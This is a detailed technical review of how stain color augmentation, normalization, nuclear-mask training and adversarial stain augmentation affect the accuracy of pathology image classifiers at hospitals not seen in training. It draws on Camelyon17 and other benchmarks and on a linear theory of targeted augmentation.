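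The example is simplified, but tumors do tend to be darker, because malignant nuclei often contain more DNA and take up more hematoxylin. In *Beyond Morphology*, Kheiri, Rahnamayan and Makrehchi (2026) trained simple classifiers on color statistics alone. On breast tissue at 100× magnification, the best of twelve combinations of statistics and classifier distinguished benign from malignant with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) of 89%. At 200×, the best of the twelve scored 39%. This is well below the 50% expected by chance with two classes, although Kheiri and colleagues call the 200× results close to chance. Such a low score would be expected if the relation between color and diagnosis had changed between the training and test images.

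Slides from different hospitals also differ in ways that color matching does not remove. Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, studied The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection of more than 20,000 slide images from many hospitals. They trained a network to identify which hospital had submitted a slide, and its average AUC was between 0.964 and 0.998, depending on the type of cancer. After stain normalization, the average AUC was still above 0.85 with every method they tried. A network given only clinical data, such as age and stage, averaged 0.623, so most of the signal probably comes from how hospitals prepare and scan the tissue rather than from differences between their patients.

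Some of that signal is texture. Stain normalization made some of the color statistics more alike, but measures of how neighboring pixels relate to each other still varied more between hospitals than any color statistic did. Howard and colleagues advise against simply standardizing texture as well, because it is closely tied to the biology of the tumor. (A network that can recognize the hospital doesn't necessarily use this when it makes a diagnosis, but covering the colors does nothing to prevent it.)

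Recoloring cannot correct for differences in patients or labels. *Domain Generalization in Computational Pathology* (Jahanifar, Raza and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four kinds of shift between hospitals. In covariate shift, the images differ, and the paper includes staining and scanning differences here. In prior shift, the proportions of the diagnoses differ. In posterior shift, the same image gets a different label, for instance because experts disagree about which cells are dividing. In class-conditional shift, the same diagnosis looks different, as when one hospital sees later-stage cancers. Prior shift alone can make most of a detector's alarms false. If a detector raises an alarm on 95% of patches with a dividing cell and 5% of patches without one, then 95% of its alarms are correct when half the patches contain a dividing cell, but only 16% are when one in a hundred does.

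### Useful and spurious differences

To decide which image features an augmentation should randomize, Gao and colleagues divide the features that vary between hospitals into two kinds. Useful features (they say "robust") help to predict the label at every hospital, while spurious features have no real connection with the label. A targeted augmentation randomizes the spurious features and leaves the useful ones alone.

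For the lymph-node slides of Camelyon17, they count stain color as spurious and tumor features related to cancer stage as useful. Stage varies between the three training hospitals in their version of the data. At two hospitals, most patients have the earlier stage pN1, while nearly half at the third have the later stage pN2.

They then analyze a linear model of the problem. Each hospital has p_u useful attributes, collected in a vector μ_u, and p_s spurious ones, collected in μ_s. All of them are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance τ². Every image from the hospital shows these attributes with added noise of variance σ². The label is a number rather than a class:

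y = β_obj · x_obj + β · μ_u + noise

Here x_obj is the set of features that don't depend on the hospital, such as the general appearance of tumor cells, and β_obj and β are the true weights. The spurious attributes don't appear in the formula. A linear regression predicts y from x_obj and the noisy versions of μ_u and μ_s, with no information about which attributes are useful. The ratio γ² = τ²/σ² compares the variance between hospitals with the variance among images from the same hospital.

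There are D training hospitals, and the theorems assume unlimited images from each. The regression therefore learns the effect of x_obj perfectly, and all its avoidable error comes from the hospital attributes, of which it has only D examples. If the hospital with the highest labels also happens to have the darkest scans, the regression can't learn from more of that hospital's images that the link is a coincidence.

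### What the theorems say

The theorems compare each model with the best possible linear model, one fitted to the whole population of hospitals. Excess error is the mean squared error at new hospitals beyond that model's error, averaged over random draws of the training hospitals. A convenient unit for it is

R = τ²γ²‖β‖² / (1 + γ²)

where ‖β‖ is the length of the vector β.

R is the excess error of a model that ignores every hospital-dependent feature. By Theorem 4, the excess error is exactly R, for any D, when an augmentation randomizes useful and spurious features alike. The randomized features carry no information about the label, so the regression gives them zero weight and misses the whole hospital effect, which has variance τ²‖β‖². The best linear model still misses τ²‖β‖²/(1 + γ²) of that variance, because its features are noisy measurements of the attributes, and R is the difference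 between these two errors. Adding hospitals doesn't help, because the augmentation removes the useful information from their features too.

Theorem 1 covers training without augmentation. With p = p_u + p_s and fewer hospitals than attributes (D < p),

excess error ≥ R(1 − D/p)

The attribute vectors of D hospitals span at most D of the p directions in which hospitals can differ, so the regression can learn only the part of β that lies in those directions. For randomly drawn hospitals, that part accounts on average for a fraction D/p of β's squared length. The same bound applies to flips, crops and other generic augmentations, because they don't change the hospital attributes.

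Theorem 2 covers targeted augmentation. Write K = 2(p_u + 2) ln(4Dp_u), and let r be any number between 0 and 1. If γ² > 1 and D > K/(1 − r)², then

excess error ≤ R(1/D + K / (D(1 + γ²r)²))

The bound no longer depends on the number of spurious attributes. Their randomized values carry no information, so the regression gives them zero weight and only has to learn p_u weights from D hospitals. It does this well if the hospitals vary by about the right amount in every useful direction, which is very likely once D meets the condition. Beyond that point, the bound falls roughly as (log D)/D.

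### The numbers for three hospitals

In their simulations, Gao and colleagues use 5 useful attributes, 500 spurious ones and a variance ratio of 10. With three training hospitals, Theorem 1 implies that the unaugmented model's excess error is at least 1 − 3/505 = 99.4% of R. The model therefore does little better than one that discards every useful feature, even though it has access to all of them.

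Theorem 2 doesn't apply to three hospitals. Its condition is weakest when r is close to zero, where it becomes D > 14 ln(20D), and the smallest number of hospitals that satisfies this is 108. With a single useful attribute it becomes D > 6 ln(4D), which takes 29. Just past the threshold the bound is also nearly empty, at 96% of R for 108 hospitals. It improves quickly after that. At 120 hospitals it is 43% of R, while the unaugmented model's error is at least 76%. (Gao and colleagues' own theorem comparing the two models uses rougher estimates and guarantees an advantage only from 240 to 311 hospitals.)

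Their proofs do contain an exact expression that works for any number of hospitals. For targeted augmentation, the expected excess error is R times the average, over the useful directions, of

((1 − ℓ) / (1 + γ²ℓ))²

where ℓ is the spread of the training hospitals in that direction divided by the true spread, τ². A direction in which the training hospitals don't vary at all (ℓ = 0) contributes 1, and a direction with the right spread (ℓ = 1) contributes 0. Three hospitals cannot vary in more than three directions, so with 5 useful attributes at least two directions contribute 1, and the excess error is at least 40% of R. With one useful attribute, it averages only about 3% of R.

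In this model, a perfect augmentation would help a study with three hospitals, possibly a great deal. How much it helps depends on the number of useful hospital-dependent attributes, which nobody has counted for tissue slides.

The simulations used either 100,000 or 5,000 images in total and tested each model on 1,000 new hospitals. Targeted augmentation greatly reduced the error, even when the number of hospitals was outside the guaranteed range. Generic augmentation made no difference with 100,000 images but helped with 5,000, where it kept the model from memorizing individual images. With 5,000 images and few hospitals, even discarding all the hospital features worked better than no augmentation.

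Targeted augmentation also slightly raised the error at the training hospitals when there were few of them, because spurious features help predict labels there. Someone who tests only at those hospitals could therefore conclude that stain augmentation is harmful.

### When recoloring randomizes only part of the difference

The theorems assume that the augmentation replaces every spurious attribute with a fresh random value and leaves every useful one unchanged. Stain recoloring doesn't meet the first condition, since it leaves blur, compression and much of the texture unchanged. If k spurious attributes remain, the regression is equivalent to the unaugmented problem with p_u + k attributes instead of p, and its excess error is at least R(1 − D/(p_u + k)). With three hospitals and 5 useful attributes, randomizing half of the 500 spurious attributes lowers this bound from 99.4% of R to 98.8%.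 Randomizing 475 of them lowers it to 90%, and randomizing 495 lowers it to 70%.

These figures are too pessimistic if color is the main difference between hospitals. The linear model gives all attributes the same variance, but real hospitals might differ a lot in color and very little in blur. Attributes that barely differ would do little harm if left alone. However, Howard and colleagues found texture differences, which suggests that what remains after removing color is not negligible.

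HED jitter doesn't fully randomize even the color, since a dark slide usually stays darker than a pale one. In the linear model, the jitter amounts to adding noise to the spurious features, which shrinks their weights but doesn't eliminate them. With one training hospital and the simulation's other values, spurious features account for about 99% of the model's prediction of the hospital effect. Jitter with a variance as large as the true variance between hospitals reduces that share only to about 90%.

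Gao and colleagues applied only mild jitter to Camelyon17, with s between 0.05 and 0.1, yet accuracy at an unseen hospital rose from 65% to 90%. The linear model doesn't predict so large a gain from so small a change, so something else must be contributing, possibly the way color relates to the label. In the model, a spurious feature can predict the label only by revealing which hospital an image came from. But in Gao and colleagues' version of Camelyon17, half the patches from every hospital contain tumor, so knowing the hospital doesn't help predict the label. Their color histograms show that tumor and healthy patches differ in average color at the training hospitals, so a network can instead learn a color threshold, which even mild jitter makes less reliable.

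The second assumption, that recoloring leaves useful features alone, is also doubtful. The amount of hematoxylin in a patch depends on the DNA in the nuclei, which is a useful signal, as well as on the length of the staining bath, which is spurious. Changing the amount at random obscures both. Tellez and colleagues expected color to be largely redundant, but concluded that it provided useful information after their networks trained on grayscale images did only moderately well. Recoloring can still be worth the loss if shape and structure supply most of what the classifier needs.

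The theory also assumes fixed features and predicts only how a regression will weight them, whereas a neural network learns its features. *Connect Later* (2024) reports that contrastive pretraining, which teaches a network without labels to produce similar features for altered copies of the same image, raised accuracy at Camelyon17's unseen hospital from 65.2% to 91.4%. The labeled training that followed used no targeted augmentation. The same pretraining gave almost no gain on wildlife photographs. So the 99.4% figure applies to a linear regression on fixed features, and a network trained at three hospitals can do much better.

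### The average hospital and the worst one

Gao and colleagues assume that the training hospitals and the new one are drawn at random from the same population, and their theorems are about the excess error averaged over those draws. Much of the other theory on this problem is about the worst case, as if an adversary chose the new hospital.

These aims can favor different classifiers. Suppose one classifier mislabels 4% of patches at nine hospitals and 40% at a tenth, while another mislabels 10% everywhere. The first is better on average (7.6% against 10%), but the second is better in the worst case (10% against 40%).

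Which features are useful can also depend on the aim. In the wildlife photographs that Gao and colleagues also study, the background shows the habitat, which helps to identify the animal. A model built for the average case can rely on the habitat because wild elephants don't live in Guatemala, but a model built for the worst case has to ignore it in case an African elephant appears there. Likewise, a worst-case model may have to give up tumor features that are common only at hospitals with many late-stage patients.

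Minimizing average loss and minimizing worst-case loss would have the same result for stain if the network learned to give stain no weight, because then no change in stain could cause errors at any hospital. The results differ if the network still uses stain. Random recoloring minimizes the average loss over recolorings, so a rare recoloring that causes many errors counts for little. Worst-case stain training concentrates on that recoloring. Hong's version looks for the worst case only within its own stain family and averages over everything else, including patients. Its coverage guarantee comes from 1,000 images from the training hospitals and has the same limitation as the regression, because three hospitals provide only three examples of how hospitals differ, however many images they supply.

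## Training at some hospitals and testing at others

The linear theory gives reason to expect that recoloring helps at a new hospital. Researchers test this by training classifiers with and without recoloring and comparing their performance on slides from hospitals not used in training.

### One training hospital and nine test sets

Tellez and colleagues made the first systematic comparison of this kind. They trained every classifier on slides from Radboud University Medical Center in the Dutch city of Nijmegen, for four tasks:

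- detecting dividing cells in breast cancer (14 slides, a million patches)
- detecting tumor in lymph nodes (10 slides, 300,000 patches)
- detecting epithelium, the tissue that lines glands, in the prostate (25 slides, 250,000 patches)
- sorting colorectal tissue into nine types, such as tumor, muscle and fat (54 slides, 450,000 patches)

Four of the nine test sets contain lymph-node slides from other Dutch laboratories, one contains breast slides from a public competition called TUPAC, two contain colorectal tissue, and two contain prostate tissue. One of the prostate sets came from Radboud itself but was stained and scanned differently.

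The augmentations were cumulative. The simplest level had only flips and rotations. The next added changes in shape and texture (scaling, elastic distortion, noise and slight blur). The third added brightness and contrast changes, and the last four added HSV or HED jitter, each in a light and a strong version. The team combined these seven levels with no normalization and with four normalization methods, and tried grayscale images with the first three levels, which made 38 combinations, or 152 experiments over the four tasks. They ran each experiment five times with different random starting weights, training 760 networks in total.

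The table shows the average AUC over the five runs. The first three columns of scores are for color images without normalization.

| Test set | Flips and rotations | With shape, brightness and contrast | With light HED jitter as well | Grayscale, with shape, brightness and contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lymph node, Canisius-Wilhelmina (Nijmegen) | 0.811 | 0.899 | 0.952 | 0.956 |
| Lymph node, Pathologie Oost-Nederland | 0.563 | 0.634 | 0.976 | 0.962 |
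| Lymph node, Rijnstate (Arnhem) | 0.790 | 0.741 | 0.946 | 0.935 |
| Lymph node, Utrecht | 0.406 | 0.177 | 0.968 | 0.961 |
| Dividing cells, TUPAC | 0.965 | 0.906 | 0.996 | 0.989 |
| Prostate, Radboud's second set | 0.631 | 0.936 | 0.957 | 0.939 |
| Prostate, public set | 0.624 | 0.704 | 0.879 | 0.851 |
| Colorectal, Pathologie Oost-Nederland | 0.556 | 0.684 | 0.973 | 0.972 |
| Colorectal, Heidelberg | 0.701 | 0.761 | 0.895 | 0.884 |
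| Mean of the nine | 0.672 | 0.716 | 0.949 | 0.939 |

Light HED jitter improved the score on every test set, usually by a lot. On patches from Radboud itself, color augmentation lowered the score by less than 1% on average.

### Networks that ranked the patches backwards

The strangest scores are for Utrecht, where an AUC of 0.177 is far worse than guessing. Given one tumor patch and one healthy patch, these networks gave the healthy one the higher tumor score about 82% of the time. They had learned something that separates the two kinds of tissue in Utrecht but applied it in reverse.

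With flips and rotations alone, the five networks averaged 0.406 with a standard deviation of 0.375, so at least one scored above about 0.68 and at least one below about 0.22. They were trained on the same slides and differed only in chance factors such as their starting weights. Training on the Radboud slides can evidently produce several solutions that work equally well at Radboud, some of which fail badly elsewhere. With brightness and contrast changes added, the standard deviation fell to 0.047, so all five networks were now wrong in the same way.

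A stronger or weaker stain can reverse the ranking of healthy and tumor patches if the network gives its highest scores to one particular color. Suppose healthy patches at the training hospital have a hematoxylin level of 0.8 and tumor patches 1.0, and the network scores patches near 1.0 highest. At a hospital that stains 25% more strongly, the healthy patches have a level of 1.0 and the tumor patches 1.25, so the healthy ones score higher. This reversal cannot happen if the score simply rises with the amount of dye.

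Hue was probably the misleading cue in Utrecht. Brightness changes multiply a pixel's three values by the same factor, and contrast changes move all three toward or away from the same gray. Apart from clipping, neither affects hue. A network trained with these changes can therefore still rely on hue, and may do so more than before because brightness has become unreliable. Grayscale images have no hue, and networks trained on them with only flips and rotations scored 0.938 in Utrecht. Light HED jitter changes each dye only slightly, but it does so independently, which shifts the hue.

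Brightness and contrast mattered as well as hue. On the lymph-node slides from Pathologie Oost-Nederland, grayscale networks scored only 0.692 with flips and rotations, and 0.962 once the training included brightness and contrast changes. Every network trained with HED jitter also had the shape, brightness and contrast changes, so the comparison shows that HED jitter adds a great deal to those changes, but not how well it would do alone.

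Tellez and colleagues also conclude that laboratories differ mainly in color rather than in shape or texture, because the shape changes alone helped so little. But their blur was too slight to see, so the experiment did not fairly test differences in sharpness between scanners.

### Normalization, grayscale and the strength of the jitter

Light HED jitter without normalization ranked first overall among the 38 combinations. Its average rank over the five repetitions was 1.2 (standard deviation 0.4), which corresponds to four first places and one second place.

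Normalization did help networks whose training images were augmented only with flips and rotations. Macenko's method raised their mean AUC from 0.672 to 0.867, and the team's own network for removing recoloring raised it to 0.918. But when training included light HED jitter, Macenko's method lowered the mean from 0.949 to 0.915. The largest drop, from 0.957 to 0.816, was on Radboud's second prostate set. The neural normalization methods neither helped nor hurt much with jitter.

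The one clear exception was the Heidelberg colorectal patches, where the lookup-table method reached 0.945 with some kinds of jitter, against 0.895 for the overall winner. Normalization by itself did not prevent poor results. With flips and rotations only, the style-transfer network scored 0.124 in Utrecht, worse than any of the unnormalized networks. Because normalization is also slow, Tellez and colleagues advise leaving it out when computing power is limited.

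They describe the grayscale results as mediocre, and the best grayscale combination had an average rank of only 12.2. But its AUC was on average just 0.010 below that of the top-ranked method, and it was slightly ahead on the Canisius-Wilhelmina slides. Ranks make small differences look large when many methods score almost the same. For these four tasks, color seems to have given the networks little information that they could not get elsewhere.

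The same caution applies to their advice on jitter strength. They recommend strong jitter when there is no normalization, although their best combination used light jitter without normalization. The advice fits the results for HSV jitter, where the mean AUC was 0.947 for strong jitter and 0.933 for light. For HED jitter, light did better, at 0.949 against 0.944 for strong. These differences are small and come from nine test sets, so they are weak evidence for a general rule favoring either strength.

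Strong HSV jitter includes colors that no stain produces, yet it performs similarly to light HED jitter, which is based on dyes. This suggests that realistic recoloring matters less than getting the networks to stop relying on exact color, and a crude perturbation family can do that too.

### Camelyon17-WILDS

Many later studies used Camelyon17-WILDS as a common test. This version of the Camelyon17 lymph-node data splits the five hospitals in a fixed way. Three provide the training patches, a fourth is for validation (choosing settings and deciding when to stop training), and the fifth is for testing. Half the patches contain tumor, so guessing gives an accuracy of 50%.

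Gao and colleagues trained a medium-sized network from scratch, 20 times for each method. Without augmentation, its accuracy at the test hospital averaged 65.2%. RandAugment, which applies random edits from a standard list, was the best general-purpose method at 75.3%. HED jitter reached 90.5%. Domain-adversarial training and two other methods designed to make the features the same at every hospital did no better than training without augmentation, scoring between 62.3% and 64.5%.

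The unaugmented networks again varied widely. Their standard error of 2.6 points over 20 runs implies a standard deviation of about 12 points between networks, compared with about 4 points for HED jitter. Jitter also improved accuracy on new patches from the three training hospitals, from 89.3% to 96.7%, although the linear theory had predicted a slight loss.

Gao and colleagues allowed each method ten trial runs to find its settings, and for HED jitter they searched strengths between 0.05 and 0.1. They chose the strength and the stopping point by accuracy at the fourth hospital, which was used for validation. Every method was tuned this way, so the comparison between them is fair. But the 90.5% result relied on labeled slides from that fourth hospital, and a developer with slides from only the training hospitals would have to choose the strength some other way.

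The five hospitals in Camelyon17-WILDS are the same five that supplied the lymph-node slides for Tellez and colleagues' experiment. By 2023, researchers therefore already knew that HED jitter worked well on their slides, which was another, less visible kind of help. The Camelyon17-WILDS result confirms the earlier one with a different network and three training hospitals, but it adds no new hospitals.

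Gao and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP, a large network pretrained on images paired with captions. Jitter raised its accuracy at the test hospital from 96.0% to 97.1%. This cut the error rate by about a quarter, compared with almost three quarters for the network trained from scratch. Pretraining had already given CLIP most of the robustness that the small network gained from jitter. At the training hospitals, jitter lowered CLIP's accuracy by only 0.1 points, from 99.5% to 99.4%.

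### Methods that borrow another hospital's appearance

Wagner and colleagues tested HistAuGAN, their generative recoloring network, on the same five hospitals but divided them differently. They trained classifiers at each hospital in turn and tested them at the other four, repeating everything three times. Only 7% of their tiles contained tumor, so they used the area under the precision-recall curve. This measure combines precision, the share of tiles classified as tumor that do contain it, with recall, the share of tumor tiles found. A classifier that guessed at random would score about 0.07.

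HistAuGAN scored higher than HSV jitter at every hospital. Its scores also varied less across the unseen hospitals, with a standard deviation of 0.08, against 0.14 for HSV jitter and 0.22 for flips and rotations. Utrecht and Pathologie Oost-Nederland, whose colors differ most from the rest, had the lowest scores.

This comparison may favor HistAuGAN, however. If the classifiers were trained with the released generator, which had learned from all five hospitals, their training had already exposed them to the test hospitals' colors, whereas HSV jitter uses no information about those colors. The result suggests that information about a hospital's appearance is useful, but it is weak evidence of how well HistAuGAN would work for a hospital whose slides were not used to train the generator.

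Jahanifar and colleagues ran a broader comparison of 28 algorithms for generalizing to new domains, most of them from general computer vision. They held out each domain in turn and chose settings by validating only on the remaining domains. Under this stricter rule, stain augmentation did considerably better than most of the general algorithms, which agrees with Gao and colleagues' results. Jahanifar and colleagues limit this finding to their own dataset and add that no single method suits every problem.

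*Improving Out-of-Domain Robustness with Targeted Augmentation in Frequency and Pixel Spaces* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer method that needs no knowledge of stains. It uses a Fourier transform to represent an image patch as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (the position of its crests). Outlines depend mainly on the phases, while overall color and the amount of fine detail depend on the amplitudes. The method mixes in some amplitudes from another training hospital's patch, keeps the original phases, and then blends in a little of the other patch itself.

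With this augmentation, a pretrained network was 96.3% accurate at the test hospital of Camelyon17-WILDS, compared with 91.4% without it. Mixing only amplitudes gave 95.3%. Blending only pixels gave 69.8%, much worse than no augmentation, probably because a blend of two patches can contain both tumor and healthy tissue. The 96.3% is not comparable with the 90.5% for HED jitter, because the network was first trained on unlabeled slides, and the method is designed for settings where those slides may include some from the test hospital. Wang and colleagues report that the augmentation beat HED jitter when both were used with the same kind of pretraining.

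Amplitudes carry sharpness and noise as well as color, so this method can imitate some scanner differences that a dye formula leaves out. That might explain its advantage over jitter, although the experiment doesn't separate the effects of color and sharpness.

Wang and colleagues also measured how easily a network can tell groups of patches apart. Without augmentation, it confused tumor patches from two hospitals, or healthy patches from two hospitals, only 1.5% of the time. It confused tumor and healthy patches from the same hospital 18.9% of the time, so the hospital was far easier to recognize than the disease. HED jitter changed these figures to 2.9% and 11.6%. The hospital remained almost as recognizable as before, even though this kind of jitter greatly improves accuracy at an unseen hospital. Jitter apparently stops the network from using misleading colors in its diagnosis without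 hiding where a patch comes from.

### Teaching shape instead of varying color

If the aim is to stop a network from relying on color, there are other ways to do it. Tomar, Binder and Kleppe (2024), in *Are nuclear masks all you need for improved out-of-domain generalisation?*, start from the idea that the shape and arrangement of nuclei change less between hospitals than their color and texture. They use a separate program to outline the nuclei in each training patch, which produces a mask with white nuclei on a black background. Training then works as follows:

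1. Pass both the patch and its mask through the same network.
2. Require the network to give the correct diagnosis for each.
3. Penalize the squared distance between the internal features of the patch and those of the mask.
4. In half the cases, black out everything in the patch except the nuclei, which makes it easier to bring the two sets of features together.

The loss is

L = λ‖z − z′‖² + BCE(y, ŷ) + BCE(y, ŷ′)

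where z and z′ are the features of the patch and the mask, ŷ and ŷ′ are the two predictions, and BCE is binary cross-entropy, a standard loss for yes-or-no questions. A mask has no color at all, so features that match it cannot depend much on the stain. The finished classifier needs only the ordinary image.

Tomar and colleagues trained at each Camelyon17 hospital in turn and tested at the other four, with ten networks per hospital for each method. They selected the final weights using only patches from the training hospital. The average accuracies at the unseen hospitals were:

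| Method | Without color augmentation | With color augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 62.4% | 85.5% |
| Macenko normalization | 73.3% | 82.4% |
| RandStainNA | 63.6% | 87.4% |
| Nuclear masks | 89.2% | 91.8% |

Color augmentation here means general-purpose changes to brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, plus blur, without any model of dyes. It raised accuracy by 23 points. The team picked this combination after trying several, but doesn't state which hospitals' images it used to choose. Macenko's method helped when used alone but hurt when combined with augmentation, as it had in Tellez and colleagues' experiment.

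Used alone, RandStainNA barely improved on ordinary training, probably because its random colors stayed close to those of the single training hospital. Random recoloring therefore has to produce colors outside that hospital's range to help.

The masks alone did better than color augmentation alone, without varying color at all. The improvement depended on the distance penalty, without which masks and color augmentation together reached 87.8% instead of 91.8%. Further tests support the explanation. When the team filled every nucleus with a uniform color similar to its own, accuracy hardly changed, so the network did not need the texture inside the nuclei. When they erased the nuclei and filled the gaps with plausible background, the network found almost no tumors. It was also more robust than an ordinarily trained network to most of eight kinds of image damage, including blur, noise and JPEG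 compression. These resemble some of the scanner differences that stain jitter does not reproduce.

The method needs a good program for outlining nuclei during training. It suits tasks in which nuclei provide most of the relevant information. Tomar and colleagues tested it fully on only one task, distinguishing tumor from healthy tissue, and with only one network design. A small trial with another design gave mixed results on tissue from outside Camelyon17.

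*MorphGen* (Khan, Zaidi and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea by also pushing the features of each mask away from those of other patches and averaging the network's weights over many training steps. It reports 95.4% at the unseen Camelyon17 hospitals, against 89.2% for the earlier mask method. Part of that gain may come from larger patches and longer training. The scores it lists for the older methods are the same as those in the 2024 paper, which used patches 270 pixels wide and 50 passes through the data. Khan and colleagues used patches 512 pixels wide, which show about 3.6 times as much tissue, and 500 passes. On a separate set of breast tumors, the earlier mask method scored higher when both used color augmentation.

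### What changes along with the stain

These experiments test whether a classifier works on a hospital's own slides, which is what the hospital needs. They are much less suited to explaining why a method works, because stain, scanner, tissue preparation and patients all change together from one hospital to the next. HED jitter raises the Utrecht score from 0.177 to 0.968, for example, but the original failure might have come from Utrecht's dyes, its scanner's color processing, or both.

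Radboud's second prostate set comes closest to separating these causes, since the hospital stayed the same while the staining and scanning changed. The AUC there was 0.631 with flips and rotations, so technical differences alone can greatly reduce performance. Adding shape, brightness and contrast changes raised it to 0.936, and light HED jitter to 0.957. Because the staining and scanning changed together, their effects can't be separated.

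Camelyon17 also allows a rough check of whether the scanner is the main obstacle. According to Tomar and colleagues, three of the five hospitals used the same scanner and the other two each used a different one. If the scanner were the main obstacle, networks trained at one of the three should do better, since two of their four test hospitals have a familiar scanner. With ordinary training, these networks averaged 60.5%, while networks trained at the other two hospitals averaged 65.0%. With color augmentation, the averages were 86.4% and 84.1%. A shared scanner therefore gave no obvious advantage, but the comparison is too small to settle the matter, and the hospitals also differ in how many patches they supply.

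Networks lose accuracy on a different tissue even when they are trained with recolored images. When Tomar and colleagues applied the same networks to slides of primary breast tumors, accuracy dropped from 85.5% to 71.7% with color augmentation, and from 91.8% to 78.8% with masks as well. They suggest that the experts who outlined the tumors may have followed different conventions, and that epithelial cells are almost certainly cancer in a lymph node but may be healthy in the breast. A network that has learned to treat all epithelium as tumor will make mistakes on breast tissue even if differences in stain don't affect it.

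The number of hospitals is also small. All five Camelyon17 hospitals are in the Netherlands, and each has only ten slides with detailed tumor outlines. Camelyon17-WILDS has a single test hospital, so the standard error of 0.9 points on Gao and colleagues' 90.5% accuracy measures variation between the 20 networks tested there, not between hospitals. Tomar and colleagues' results suggest that accuracy could vary widely between hospitals. With the same network design and color augmentation, training at one hospital gave an average accuracy of 93.1% at the other four, and training at another gave 74.8%.

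## Training against worst-case stain colors

With random recoloring, somebody has to choose how strong the color changes should be, and the network will already handle many of them well. Calibrated adversarial stain augmentation (CASA), which Hong published in May 2026, tries to solve both problems. For each batch of training patches, it searches for the stain change that raises the network's loss most, within limits derived from measurements of the training images.

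Training against worst-case colors can lead a network to use different features than training with random jitter does. Suppose again that tumor patches have 1.0 of hematoxylin and healthy ones 0.8, and that a network uses only this amount. Random factors between 0.8 and 1.2 make the two ranges overlap, but with equal numbers of both kinds, a threshold of 0.96 still classifies 80% of the recolored patches correctly. The amount of dye therefore remains useful to the network. A worst-case search with the same limits lightens the tumor patches to 0.8 and darkens the healthy ones to 0.96. No threshold then classifies more than half of them correctly, so the network needs to use another feature, such as shape.

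The result depends on how far the search may change the dye. If the limit is 10%, the palest tumor patch (0.90) is still darker than the darkest healthy one (0.88), so even worst-case training lets the network rely on the dye. The ranges begin to overlap at about 11%. With a very large limit, the network also loses a real clue, because malignant nuclei tend to take up more hematoxylin.

### One training step

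CASA builds on the Beer-Lambert formula and looks for

the maximum over δ_W and δ_h of L(f(I₀ exp(−(W + δ_W)(h ⊙ (1 + δ_h)))), y)

Here δ_W changes the directions of the two stain vectors, δ_h changes the amounts of the two dyes, and ⊙ means that each dye's amount gets its own factor. A training step goes as follows:

1. Estimate the stain matrix W with Macenko's method and find the concentrations h by least squares. CASA does this once per batch.
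2. Rebuild the patches with the current δ_W and δ_h, pass them through the network and compute the loss.
3. Compute how the loss depends on δ_W and δ_h, and move both in the direction that raises it fastest.
4. Project the result back into the budget. A stain vector may turn by at most 20.2 degrees and must keep length one. Each dye's factor, 1 + δ_h, must stay between 0.013 and 1.987.
5. Carry out steps 2 to 4 five times in all.
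6. Rebuild the patches one last time and update the network's weights to lower the loss on them.

Each batch thus takes six passes forward and backward through the network, where ordinary training takes one.

If the search moves hematoxylin to its lower limit, the purple pixel from earlier changes from (146, 89, 191) to about (245, 154, 241), almost the pink of eosin alone. At the upper limit, it becomes a dark violet, (88, 51, 152). Turning the hematoxylin vector 20.2 degrees toward eosin, with the amounts of both stains unchanged, gives a magenta of about (182, 76, 204).

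As Hong describes it, the network trains only on the recolored patches. Tellez and colleagues' condition is that the recolored images still include the original colors, and nothing in CASA ensures this. Rebuilding a patch from two dyes also discards any color the dyes don't account for, such as color from blood, ink or channel mixing in the scanner's software. The trained classifier presumably receives unprocessed slides, which still contain those colors.

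### Results at one unseen hospital

Hong tested CASA on Camelyon17-WILDS, which has three training hospitals and one test hospital. Hong trained a medium-sized network from scratch five times for each method.

Two of the comparison methods also search for a worst case, though among general image changes. *AdvST* (Zheng, Huai and Zhang, 2023) combines up to three of twelve standard edits, such as rotations and changes of hue or brightness, and adjusts their settings by gradient steps. A penalty, rather than a fixed budget, keeps the network's features for the edited image close to those for the original. *Adversarial Style Augmentation for Domain Generalized Urban-Scene Segmentation* (Zhong, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) computes the mean and standard deviation of each color channel, six numbers per image, and moves them one gradient step in the direction that raises the loss.

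Both methods had done well on other images. Networks that learned from one collection of handwritten digits, for example, averaged 49.3% accuracy on four other collections with ordinary training and 80.1% with AdvST.

Hong also ran the opposite of CASA, searching the same stain parameters for changes that lower the loss. The table gives the percentages for the test hospital. The worst group is presumably the slide on which a classifier did worst.

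| Method | Accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| CASA | 93.9 ± 1.6 | 84.9 ± 0.9 |
| HED jitter, strong (0.2) | 88.4 ± 7.3 | 76.1 ± 13.5 |
| RandStainNA | 85.2 ± 6.7 | 57.6 ± 21.3 |
| HED jitter, light (0.05) | 80.4 ± 6.6 | 66.1 ± 10.3 |
| Macenko normalization | 78.0 ± 14.7 | 46.0 ± 17.5 |
| Search for loss-lowering stains | 71.4 ± 12.7 | 43.2 ± 14.5 |
| Domain-adversarial training | 69.8 ± 4.1 | 53.1 ± 5.8 |
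| Worst-case channel statistics | 64.8 ± 9.8 | 46.8 ± 9.3 |
| Ordinary training | 63.9 ± 11.3 | 36.1 ± 9.4 |
| AdvST | 56.4 ± 7.1 | 31.7 ± 14.9 |

CASA beats ordinary training by 30 points, far more than chance could explain. Its 5.5-point lead over strong HED jitter is less certain. If the ± figures are standard deviations over the five runs, the difference has a standard error of about 3.3 points, so it could be due to chance.

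The evidence that CASA is more consistent is better. Its standard deviation is less than a quarter of the one for strong HED jitter, and with normally distributed scores a gap that large would arise by chance in only about 1% of such comparisons. The two results may even have the same cause. Four runs at 91.7% and one at 75.3% would produce exactly the mean and spread in the table for strong HED jitter. CASA's main benefit could then be that it avoids the occasional bad run, which is worth having, since a developer with no slides from the new hospital can't tell a bad run from a good one. (Hong doesn't list the individual runs, so this is only one possibility.)

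The HED figures also look low. Gao and colleagues tuned each method on the validation hospital and reached 90.5% at the same test hospital with jitter strengths between 0.05 and 0.1. CASA's advantage over well-tuned jitter may therefore be closer to three points than five, although the two papers may average over patches and slides differently.

In Gao and colleagues' experiment, domain-adversarial training barely improved on ordinary training. It may work better as an addition to recoloring than as a replacement. In *Domain-adversarial neural networks to address the appearance variability of histopathology images* (2017), color augmentation was the best single method for detecting dividing cells, and adding domain-adversarial training to it gave the best results overall.

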